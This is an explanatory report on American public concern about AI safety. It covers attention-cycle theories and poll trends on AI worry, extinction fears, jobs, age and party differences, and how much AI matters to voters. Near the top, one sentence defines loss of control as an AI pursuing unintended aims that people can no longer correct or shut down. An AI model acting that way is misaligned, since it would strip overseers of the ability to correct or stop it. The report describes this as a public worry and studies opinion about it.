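# Public Concern About AI Safety in the United States, and Whether It Can Outlast the News

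## What public concern is, and why it might fade

Public concern about AI safety is worry among ordinary people that artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm. For years, only a small circle of researchers and philosophers in the United States paid much attention to the subject. Now pollsters ask about it, legislators write bills about it, and candidates raise it in campaigns. It is uncertain whether this attention will last. New technologies have alarmed Americans before, and news coverage eventually shifted to other subjects.

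One concern about AI safety is misuse, such as a terrorist group using an AI system to help make a biological weapon. Another is loss of human control, in which a system pursues aims its developers never intended and people can no longer correct it or shut it down. The most extreme is extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all humans. These concerns are mostly about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

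Worries about jobs, privacy or the effect of data centres on electricity bills differ from worry about extinction. Workers know about layoffs and households can read their bills, but nobody can check the risk of extinction that way, so most people's sense of its size depends on what experts, companies, politicians and journalists tell them. The difference also complicates polling, because someone who says AI worries them may be thinking of call-centre jobs rather than extinction.

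### Concern, priority and attention

People often use "public concern" to mean three different things. Concern, strictly, is the share of people who tell pollsters that something worries them. Priority, which political scientists also call salience, is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, as when they name the country's main problem or choose a candidate. Attention is how much news coverage, searching and conversation an issue gets in a given period.

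Suppose a pollster surveys an electorate of 100 voters. Seventy say advanced AI worries them. Asked which issue matters most to them, 5 name AI, and 2 say a candidate's position on AI would change their vote. A newspaper could run "Seven in ten voters fear AI", "Only one voter in twenty calls AI the top issue", or "AI would sway just 2 percent of voters". Supporters of regulation will quote the first headline, and opponents will quote the second.

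All of these numbers are accurate, but each is misleading on its own. The 70 may be just as worried about crime, prices and their children's schools, since people can report a worry without giving anything up. The 5 who rank AI first may have no effect on the result, because they may already support the candidate who agrees with them. Even the 2 can decide a close race. If a candidate leads by 51 to 49 and both voters switch to the opponent, the opponent wins. If they switch in opposite directions, the result stays the same.

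The numbers can also move separately. In a recession, the 70 may stay at 70 while the 5 fall to 1, because people asked for the top issue have to choose. Mueller (1996) wrote that the standard version of the question, which asks for the most important problem facing the country, "poses something of a contest" among all the troubles in the news. A fall in priority is therefore weak evidence that anyone has stopped worrying. Resources' *Public Opinion on the Environment* described such a split in 1996, when concern for the environment was universal and most Americans had turned to other things.

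Press attention to an issue can rise sharply without raising public concern. Nisbet and Huge (2006) trace one case in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*. In 2000, a laboratory test commissioned by a coalition of interest groups found StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only as animal feed, in taco shells. The *Washington Post* ran the story on September 18, Kraft Foods announced a nationwide recall four days later, and press coverage of plant biotechnology reached a historic peak. Yet public concern remained minimal in polls, and regulation changed only slightly.

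### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of why interest in a problem fades comes from the economist Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*. His example was the environment, then a newly popular cause, but he thought the pattern common to most key domestic problems. In his view, most American "crises" owe less to changes in real conditions than to a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. He divided this issue-attention cycle into five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order:

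1. In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups may be alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public later takes an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm follow, often after dramatic events such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened, and they are also confident that society can solve the problem fairly soon. Downs attributed part of that confidence to the pressure on American politicians to claim that every problem has a solution.
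3. Next comes a spreading realisation of the cost. A real solution would take a great deal of money and would require sacrifices from large groups. Part of the problem turns out to come from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, and people go on buying them because they want to get around.
4. Intense interest then gradually declines. Some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and suppress the thought of it, and others are simply bored. Some other issue is usually entering its own second stage by then, with the advantage of novelty.
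5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a long limbo, with less attention and occasional revivals.

In the last stage of Downs's cycle, attention falls from its peak but stays somewhat above its original level. Downs held that problems that have been through the cycle almost always receive more attention, effort and concern, on average, than problems the public has yet to discover. He also expected the agencies and programmes created during the surge to persist. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, an agency of the 1960s War on Poverty, which was still running programmes in 1972 although poverty had faded as a central issue. But the Community Services Administration replaced it in 1975, and Congress abolished that agency in 1981.

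Downs thought that only some major problems go through the cycle, and that these generally meet three conditions to some degree. First, a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than most people do. Second, the suffering comes from social arrangements that significantly benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Third, the problem is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is. The riots held public attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes dropped sharply when the footage stopped.

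AI safety fits these conditions unevenly. It meets the second, because many people and some powerful companies benefit from AI. Whether it meets the third depends on whether alarming incidents keep happening. The first is harder to apply, because Downs was thinking of people who suffer now, such as the poor. The worst outcomes people fear from AI would fall on everyone at once and have not happened, so most people have no daily experience of the harm to hold their attention.

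Downs worked from observation and offered no measurements. Peters and Hogwood tried to supply some in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They coded 2,071 events between 1933 and 1982 in which a US federal organisation was created, replaced or abolished. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade of activity, which came when public concern was highest or just afterwards. In areas where they could compare the years before and after the peak, such as defence, welfare and transportation, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before it.

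That supports Downs's claim that the cycle has lasting effects, at least inside government. It is weaker evidence about the public, because governments can reorganise for reasons that have little to do with public concern. Peters and Hogwood acknowledged that a reorganisation sometimes changes the structure of government without changing policy.

They also found that Downs never made clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. If they realise it before, the surge of concern may pass without any lasting result. If they realise it after, there is already an agency with a budget, staff and clients who will resist losing it. For supporters of AI regulation, this is an argument for legislating early in a surge. Opponents can argue that a law passed before people understand its cost may be hard to undo.

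### Two rival accounts

In 1988, the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk treated public attention as a limited resource that problems compete for in "public arenas" such as the news media and Congress. Each arena has a carrying capacity, because a newspaper has only so many pages and a committee only so many days for hearings. Unless that capacity grows, a problem that gains attention pushes another out. A few problems get a great deal of attention, some get a moderate amount, and the great majority get almost none.

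On this view, problems don't go through a fixed sequence of stages. A problem can lose public attention before anyone has worked out the cost of solving it, because something more dramatic has happened, and it can return when its promoters find a new way to define it. The StarLink story, for example, broke during a very close presidential race, and Nisbet and Huge point out that the dispute over the Florida vote count overshadowed any political consequences. Downs mentioned competition only as something that helps bring on the fourth stage. For Hilgartner and Bosk it operates from the start, so the future of AI as an issue depends partly on wars, recessions and scandals that have nothing to do with AI.

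The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones were more interested in what public attention does than in how long it lasts. Most of the time, small communities of specialists make most policy, and they make only minor adjustments. Baumgartner and Jones call such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. A policy monopoly depends on rules that keep outsiders away and on a favourable public image, such as progress or economic growth. Occasionally the image changes, newcomers get involved, and each move prompts others, a process known as positive feedback. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) argued that even a brief period of such feedback can affect policy for decades.

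Their clearest example is crime. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) tracked press coverage of crime, the share of Americans who named it the most important problem, and the number of congressional hearings on it. All three rose together in the late 1960s. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three trends stopped moving together after 1968, but by then the law was in force and the government was spending the money.

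After public attention falls, the laws, agencies, funded groups and habits of reporting it produced remain, but they don't necessarily favour the people who raised the alarm. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones describe waves of enthusiasm in which politicians become convinced of a new policy and build institutions to promote it, often with no serious opposition. A burst of attention to a technology can entrench either its industry or its regulators, depending on whether people are excited or afraid.

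Downs and his rivals agree that intense public interest is usually brief, but they disagree about how much that matters. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, public concern that fades within a year may still have made a difference if legislation passed in the meantime.

### Events, cues and how to tell whether a worry has lasted

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as an accident, that puts a problem on the political agenda. It can start a surge of public concern but rarely sustains it. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in the Washington Monthly on coverage of shootings, observed that a dramatic event brings heavy news coverage, which inevitably declines unless new events keep drawing journalists back. The public then turns to other things.

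Elite cues are signals from party leaders and other trusted figures that people use to form opinions on unfamiliar issues. Few voters have studied AI, so they might rely on such cues to judge it. Researchers disagree about how much people depend on them. John Zaller's influential model of public opinion assumes that people need explicit cues from party elites before they can evaluate a persuasive message. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* reports that opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not follow the pattern Zaller's model predicts. In two experiments reported in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock 2011), information about a policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as party cues did, though Bullock notes that people rarely have much information. Epicenter's *Elite Cues or Social Cues?* summarises work on foreign policy by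 Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff, who argue that cues persuade most when they come from people we trust, who need not be politicians. On their account, scientists, clergy or friends could shape opinion on AI, even after party leaders have taken sides.

To tell a worry that lasted from one that faded, an observer has to keep following four measures after the peak:

- news attention, meaning the amount of coverage the issue receives;
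- opinion, meaning the share of people who say the issue worries them or who want something done about it;
- priority, meaning the share who rank it above other issues or vote on it;
- institutional legacy, meaning the laws and organisations left behind.

The fourth needs to be recorded separately because public priority is a poor guide to it. Good Authority's *How policymakers ignore the public's priorities* reports a study of 268 scholarly histories of US domestic policy since 1945. Significant new laws, executive actions and court decisions on an issue were no more likely when Americans considered it the country's most important problem than at other times. Crime in the late 1960s may therefore be an exception. Baumgartner and colleagues caution that reaching the top of the agenda does not guarantee major change, and they found that government action reflects public priorities less where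 institutional obstacles are greater. A congressional committee can hold a hearing within weeks of an alarm, but a statute normally needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, and by then the public may be thinking about something else.

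## What surveys show about American views of AI risk

The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, has asked national samples of American adults almost the same question six times since 2021, about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reported the latest result, from 3,488 adults in June 2026. The survey dates below come from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), and the figures are percentages of all adults.

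| Field dates | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern rose by 15 points in under five years, and 14 of those points came between December 2022 and the start of August 2023. All other consecutive surveys differ by two points or less. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for 2026 and 1.6 points for the larger 2025 survey (Pew Research Center, 2025), so the small changes since 2023 could easily be chance. The surveys before and after the jump used identical wording, though Pew had slightly reworded the question after 2021, when it referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs".

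OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Pew surveyed Americans less than two weeks later and found concern still at 38 percent, so the release had no immediate effect on this measure. Concern rose over the following months, as people tried chatbots and prominent researchers began to warn the public. Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) points to the same period. It compared polls from 2021 and 2023 and found Americans significantly more wary of AI's effect on everyday life, although their knowledge of AI and their reported dealings with it had not changed. That suggests people were reacting more to what they heard about AI than to their own experience of it.

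Pessimism about AI is much older than ChatGPT. In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans whether AI would do society more good or more harm, and 39 percent expected more harm while 20 percent expected more good. Monmouth University (2023) repeated the question in 2015 and January 2023. The share expecting more harm barely changed, at 42 and then 41 percent, but the share expecting more good fell to 11 and then 9 percent.

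### What has changed since 2023

Pew's results have been flat since 2023, but the intensity of people's concern could still have changed. Pew asks whether people feel more concerned or more excited about AI, so someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is badly frightened in 2026 would give the same answer both times. Other pollsters have found more change.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) draws on a yearly survey with Bentley University, which began asking about AI in 2023. That year, 40 percent of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. The figure fell over the next two years to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The share who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose to 31 percent in 2025 and fell to 27 percent in 2026, still above its level in 2023 and 2024.

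Quinnipiac University's telephone polls showed a larger change over roughly the same year. In April 2025, 44 percent of adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. By March 2026, the share was 55 percent, according to Quinnipiac's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 adults. The share expecting more good fell by only 4 points, from 38 to 34 percent, and the share with no opinion fell by 7. Much of the increase in concern may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

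Quinnipiac's 55 percent and Gallup's 39 percent, both from 2026, are compatible because the polls asked different questions. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent chose that. Quinnipiac doesn't offer that option, and it asks about daily life, whereas Gallup asks about AI's effect overall. How each poll's results change over time is more informative than the gap between the two polls.

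Polls are also hard to compare over time because each one reaches different people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania addressed this by surveying mostly the same people twice. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports surveys of 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The share who expected AI's impact on the country over the next ten years to be negative was 41.9 percent in the spring and 39.5 percent in the summer, a difference well within sampling error. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, which suggests that the survey could detect changes in opinion.

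The total held steady because individual shifts roughly cancelled out, with some people becoming gloomier and others more hopeful. Annenberg reports a correlation of 0.64 between people's spring and summer answers on AI's expected impact, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people have a settled forecast for the next ten years.

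### Fear of human extinction

Those questions concern AI in general, but Monmouth University was early in asking about extinction. It asked how worried people were that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". *The Good and Mostly Bad of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), its telephone poll of 1,005 adults, found that 44 percent were very or somewhat worried. When Monmouth polled 805 adults in January 2023, 55 percent were, and the share who were very worried had grown from 16 to 25 percent. So this fear had increased before the jump in Pew's series, during years when Monmouth found no growth in general pessimism.

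The polling firm YouGov has more often asked a similar question, about how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov first asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 and repeated the question within days in a smaller poll. Later results come from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), from a report by the trade publisher MarketingProfs, from YouGov (2025) and from YouGov (2026).

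| Date of survey | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46 |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46 |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43 |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36 |
| March 2025 | – | 37 |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43 |
| March 31–April 2, 2026 | 1,099 | 45 |

Some of these differences are too small to interpret. If two polls each have a margin of error of 4 points, the margin on the difference between them is about 5.7 points (the square root of 4² + 4²). The ten-point fall between April 2023 and late 2024 and the nine-point recovery by 2026 both exceed that margin. The rise from 37 to 43 percent in the spring of 2025 barely exceeds it, and the last change, from 43 to 45 percent, falls within it.

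The dip is the closest these series come to showing a worry that faded after its first burst of publicity. It was modest and had largely reversed by June 2025. In April 2026, 18 percent of adults were "very concerned," compared with 19 percent in early April 2023.

### How wording changes the extinction figure

The share of Americans who appear to fear extinction from AI can range from a small minority to a majority, depending on the question. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reported that the magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters on whether extinction from AI was likely. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction from a list.

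| What people had to say | Poll | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They are worried that AI could eventually threaten human existence | Monmouth University, January 2023 | 55 |
| They are concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 46 |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to end the human race | YouGov, April 2023 | 44 |
| Extinction because of AI is likely | Jain, May–June 2026 | 27 |
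| AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16 |

Monmouth's wording is the easiest to agree with, because something that "could eventually pose a threat" may never do any damage. "Concerned about the possibility" is ambiguous, because it can refer to how probable the outcome is or how terrible it would be. A homeowner can be concerned enough about fire to buy insurance while thinking a fire very unlikely. "Likely" refers more clearly to probability, so one would expect a smaller share of people to agree.

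The two figures were close in YouGov's April 2023 poll, at 44 and 46 percent. Respondents had just considered the end of humanity over the next 10, 100, 1,000 and one million years, and they were rating AI alongside eight other threats, including asteroids and an alien invasion. That may have made them more inclined to call many things likely. Seventy percent said it was at least somewhat likely that nuclear weapons would wipe out humanity, and 62 percent said the same of an act of God. The lower figure in *The Argument*'s poll comes from registered voters three years later, so it is not evidence that belief in extinction has fallen.

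The list question produced the lowest figure because respondents had to choose among the threats. Fifty-five percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change, 26 percent a pandemic and 22 percent an asteroid. In 2023, when people could express concern about each threat separately, AI ranked above asteroids.

More people seem to report concern about human extinction when a survey names a cause. Early in the April 2023 poll, before mentioning any particular threat, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43 percent said they were concerned. Later in the poll, 46 percent were concerned about AI ending the human race, and 66 percent about nuclear weapons doing so. Logically, the first figure should be at least as large as the others, since anyone who fears that AI will end the human race also fears that the human race will end. YouGov called this pattern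 an example of the conjunction fallacy, the habit of judging a specific story more probable than the general event that includes it.

Some respondents may also agree with whatever scenario they read. Android Central (2025) reported that most Americans in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults think AI will destroy humanity one day. In the same poll, 61 percent said it was somewhat or very likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence. A person can hold both views, because AI could do great damage without being smarter than people. Still, the two majorities together are a reason to treat each result with caution.

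Asking for a numerical probability would remove some of the ambiguity, but none of the series above does so. Suppose ten people put the chance of extinction from AI at 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 30 and 50 percent. The average is 10 percent, and the median, the midpoint of the ranked answers, is 1.5 percent. Nobody in the group thinks extinction is more likely than not, but the eight people who gave a number above zero could all say that the possibility concerns them. A pollster could therefore report 80 percent concern, an average risk estimate of 10 percent or a median estimate of 1.5 percent from the same ten people.

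Survey results on extinction risk are also hard to interpret without a time frame, which can change the answers substantially. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 adults in April 2023, it asked about extinction within 10 years and within 50. YouGov's question about concern sets no limit, so it doesn't distinguish people who expect disaster within a year from those who expect it centuries from now. In an April 2023 YouGov poll about the end of humanity from any cause, 18 percent of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely within a decade, and 51 percent within a thousand years.

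### Who answers and who pays

YouGov draws its respondents from an opt-in panel of people who signed up to take surveys. Pew and Annenberg also interview mostly online, but they recruit their panels by random selection, and Quinnipiac's interviewers dial random telephone numbers. This difference matters because a margin of error covers only the chance error in random sampling. It does not include any error that arises if volunteers differ from other people in ways the pollster has not measured.

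Pollsters try to correct for this by weighting, or counting some answers more than others until the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and past votes. In YouGov's April 2026 survey the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one respondent's answers could count almost a hundred times as much as another's. Weighting by age and vote cannot correct for every difference. People who join online panels are presumably more at ease with computers than people who don't, and that may well affect what they think of AI. Pew used to lend tablets and data plans to panel members without home internet, and it now interviews some of them by telephone.

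YouGov's repeated surveys on extinction risk from AI are still useful for tracking change, because any fixed bias in the panel should affect each survey about equally. They are less reliable for estimating the true level of concern in any one year.

Advocacy groups and companies also commission polls, and readers tend to suspect them of loaded wording. Wording made little difference in one test in April 2023, when YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support for a pause was 57 percent with no argument attached, 61 percent with a sentence about technology leaders who feared "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60 percent when YouGov added the critics' reply. An earlier YouGov poll that used the second version found 69 percent support, 8 points more than the same wording received in the test. The largest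 difference among the three versions was 4 points.

A sponsor has more influence over which questions to ask and which answers to publish. A group that wants regulation might ask whether companies should have to test dangerous systems before selling them. A trade association might ask whether Washington should hold back American firms while China catches up. Each could get a majority for its side and report it accurately. Even when a poll has no obvious sponsor, readers see only part of the questionnaire. YouGov left 55 other questions out of its April 2026 release, so readers have to trust that none of them affected the answers on AI.

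### Which worries rank highest

That April 2026 survey is the best source for comparing worries because it used the same scale for all of them. YouGov showed each respondent a random 10 of 15 possible effects of AI and asked everyone about extinction in a separate question. These are some of the results, as percentages.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
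| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63 | 81 |
| A decline of human oversight in decision-making | 57 | 80 |
| The erosion of personal privacy | 54 | 81 |
| Manipulation of human behaviour | 53 | 80 |
| The replacement of human jobs | 45 | 76 |
| The creation of harmful weapons | 44 | 72 |
| Help for criminal activities | 39 | 69 |
| The end of the human race | 18 | 45 |

Americans are far less concerned about extinction than about other AI risks. Of the 15 items, reinforcement of social biases drew the least concern, though 65 percent were at least somewhat concerned about it. Deepfakes ranked at the top of the list and crime near the bottom, although both involve misuse, perhaps because people have seen deepfakes and find a weapon designed with AI harder to picture.

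No item here directly measures concern about losing control of AI. The closest is the decline of human oversight, which ranks second by strong concern, but respondents may be thinking of an insurer that lets software reject claims rather than a system that resists being switched off. The high score does show that many people care whether humans stay in charge of decisions, which is useful for anyone trying to explain the more technical worry about loss of control.

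Polls agree that most Americans expect AI to harm privacy. Annenberg asked about AI's likely effect on 13 areas of life over the next ten years, though not all in the same survey. Respondents were most pessimistic about privacy and data security, where 69 percent expected harm and 6 percent expected improvement. Smaller majorities expected harm to children's safety online (61 percent) and jobs (58 percent). Medical research was the only area where more people expected improvement than harm, 57 percent to 16 percent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 71 percent of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February 2026 thought AI would make their personal information less secure. In the same survey, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly.

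Worry about jobs has grown most clearly. Pew found that 71 percent of adults in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Between 2025 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 73 to 79 percent in Gallup's polls, which asked about the next ten years, and from 56 to 70 percent in Quinnipiac's, which stated no period.

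Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. In Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 30 percent of workers were at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, up from 24 percent in May 2023 and 21 percent in April 2025 (Quinnipiac University, 2026). YouGov, which asks about losing a job or having hours or pay cut, found almost no change, with 35 percent of workers concerned in July 2023 and 36 percent in April 2026. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41 percent of employed people worried about losing their job or some of their hours.

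### Who is worried, and how that has changed

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI has stayed within two points since 2023, but the age groups have moved in opposite directions. These are the percentages for each group.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 52 | 47 |
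| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 56 | 59 |

Adults under 30 were the least concerned group in 2023 but are now more concerned than people aged 50 to 64, whose concern has fallen by 12 points. Gallup also found growing concern among young adults. The share of under-30s who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share in this group who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent.

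Worry about jobs is a likely reason. Pew found that 73 percent of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs in 2026, up from 61 percent two years earlier, and Gallup's figure for the same age group rose from 62 to 75 percent in one year. But CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), which reports a YouGov poll from May, found that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses.

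Young adults have become more negative about AI in general, but fear of extinction does not explain the change, because that fear seems to have fallen among them. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 30 percent of people aged 65 and over. By April 2026, the figures were 43 percent for the younger group and 44 percent for the older. Each figure is based on a few hundred people at most and could be off by seven points or more, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 17-point fall among the young.

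Even the age gap in 2023 is uncertain. Three months before that poll, a Monmouth telephone poll had found the reverse, with 46 percent of people aged 18 to 34 worried about AI's threat to human existence, compared with 61 percent of those aged 55 and over. The two polls differed in their wording and in how they found respondents. A single poll is not enough to show that one generation fears extinction more than another.

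Women express more concern than men about AI in general. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, 87 percent of women and 73 percent of men were at least somewhat concerned, and 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned. But women and men were about equally concerned about human extinction from AI in YouGov's April 2026 poll, at 46 and 45 percent.

Democrats and Republicans differ mostly in how concerned they are about AI. Quinnipiac found 89 percent of Democrats and 78 percent of Republicans concerned, but 49 percent of Democrats were very concerned, compared with 28 percent of Republicans. YouGov found 52 percent of Democrats, 48 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of independents concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Question wording can reverse which party appears more concerned. When YouGov asked people to choose the three most likely causes of extinction, 18 percent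 of Republicans and 12 percent of Democrats picked AI, probably because 56 percent of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change.

The parties are further apart on what to do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In a January 2023 Monmouth poll, 70 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans favoured a federal agency for AI modelled on the one that approves medicines. The questions are too different to measure a trend, but the answers suggest that Republicans are more willing to say regulation is too weak than to support a new agency. Confidence in the government depends partly on who runs it. Gottfried and colleagues found that in 2026 Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, the reverse of 2024, when a Democrat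 was president.

Surveys differ on whether people who use AI are more worried about it. In April 2023, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about extinction, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them. But in Annenberg's 2026 surveys, the heaviest users were the most hopeful about AI's effect on the country. In the summer survey, 29 percent of them expected a negative impact, compared with 54 percent of people who had not used AI in the past month. The questions were different, and someone can find AI useful, expect it to do good on balance, and still think there is a small chance of catastrophe. The frequent users of early 2023 were also an unusual group, since chatbots had been widely used for only a few months.

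People who dislike a technology tend to avoid it, so AI users would worry less than non-users even if using AI did nothing to reduce worry. Between Annenberg's two waves, the share of adults who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16 to 21 percent, and the share of those non-users who expected a negative impact rose from 46 to 54 percent. The groups are small, but both increases are consistent with some people having turned against AI and stopped using it.

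## How much AI weighs with voters

In a Fox News poll published on May 28, 2026, 40 percent of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 percent said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). The next day, the magazine *The Argument* began its own poll of registered voters, in which only 6 percent listed AI among their top two issues.

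The polls don't conflict, because a voter can call any number of things urgent but can choose only two top issues.

*The Argument*'s poll is more useful for studying the gap between worry and priority because it asked the same 3,008 people about both. Jain reported that 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that 25 percent thought so but did not rank AI among their top two priorities. That leaves about 2 percent of all voters in the poll who thought extinction was likely and ranked AI in their top two.

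| | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Do not think so | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7 percent of the voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction ranked it among their top two issues (2 out of 27), compared with about 5 percent of everyone else (4 out of 73). These estimates are rough because Jain reports whole percentages, and a one-point rounding error matters a great deal when the figure is 2. The true gap could be several points wider, or the second group's share could be the larger one. Even so, more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely ranked two other issues above AI.

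About two-thirds of the 6 percent of voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction was likely. They may have been thinking of jobs, children or a nearby data centre, and some may want fewer rules on AI.

### Gallup's open question

Gallup's monthly question is a harder test of priority because people must name a problem themselves, without a list to choose from. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" The table combines the July results with those in Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, a running record of the series. Figures are percentages of adults in 2026.

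| Month | Economic problems (all) | Government or poor leadership | Immigration | War in the Middle East | Advancement of computers/technology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 28 | 32 | 10 | 1 | under 0.5 |
| February | 25 | 29 | 20 | under 0.5 | under 0.5 |
| March | 32 | 28 | 14 | 5 | under 0.5 |
| April | 32 | 28 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| May | 37 | 26 | 8 | 5 | under 0.5 |
| June | 36 | 26 | 9 | 4 | under 0.5 |
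| July | 28 | 28 | 12 | 3 | under 0.5 |
| August | 38 | 25 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| September | 31 | 30 | 10 | 7 | 1 |

In a sample of 1,200, under 0.5 percent means fewer than six people. An earlier Gallup release (2026) shows that the technology category did not exceed 1 percent in November or December 2025 either.

This category is an imperfect measure of concern about AI. Gallup's table has no separate line for AI, and "advancement of computers/technology" could also cover complaints about smartphones. Some answers about AI might also be counted elsewhere, such as under unemployment if a person says AI is taking people's jobs, or under government if a person says Washington is failing to control AI companies. The unemployment answers can't change the picture much, because mentions of unemployment never exceeded 3 percent between January and September. Even if all of them had been about AI, the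 two categories together would have stayed below 4 percent in every month.

The format of the question is a bigger limitation. Gallup accepts more than one answer, but the totals for 2026 run from 133 to 140 percent, so people name fewer than two problems on average. Suppose 100 people all rank prices first, the government second and AI third, and each names their top two. AI would score zero. If they had all ranked it tenth a year earlier, it would have scored zero then too, so Gallup's series would not show the rise.

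A score of 1 percent in Gallup's series doesn't prove that an issue has no political weight. Neither abortion nor the environment exceeded 1 percent between January and September 2026. Yet when Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked how important various issues would be to people's vote for Congress, 47 percent called abortion very important and 40 percent said the same of climate change.

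Answers to Gallup's question shift quickly when an issue suddenly dominates national discussion, but mentions of AI did not jump in the same way. The share of respondents naming immigration doubled from 10 to 20 percent between January and February, then fell to 8 percent by May. The share naming war in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February to 8 percent in April, after the United States took military action against Iran.

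### Closed lists

Pollsters can also read people a list of issues and ask them to rate each one or choose among them. This helps issues that people care about but wouldn't think to mention. Five days before the midterms, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reported that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led Gallup's list. AI was not among the top issues there either. The report also found that Democrats rated most issues as more important than Republicans did.

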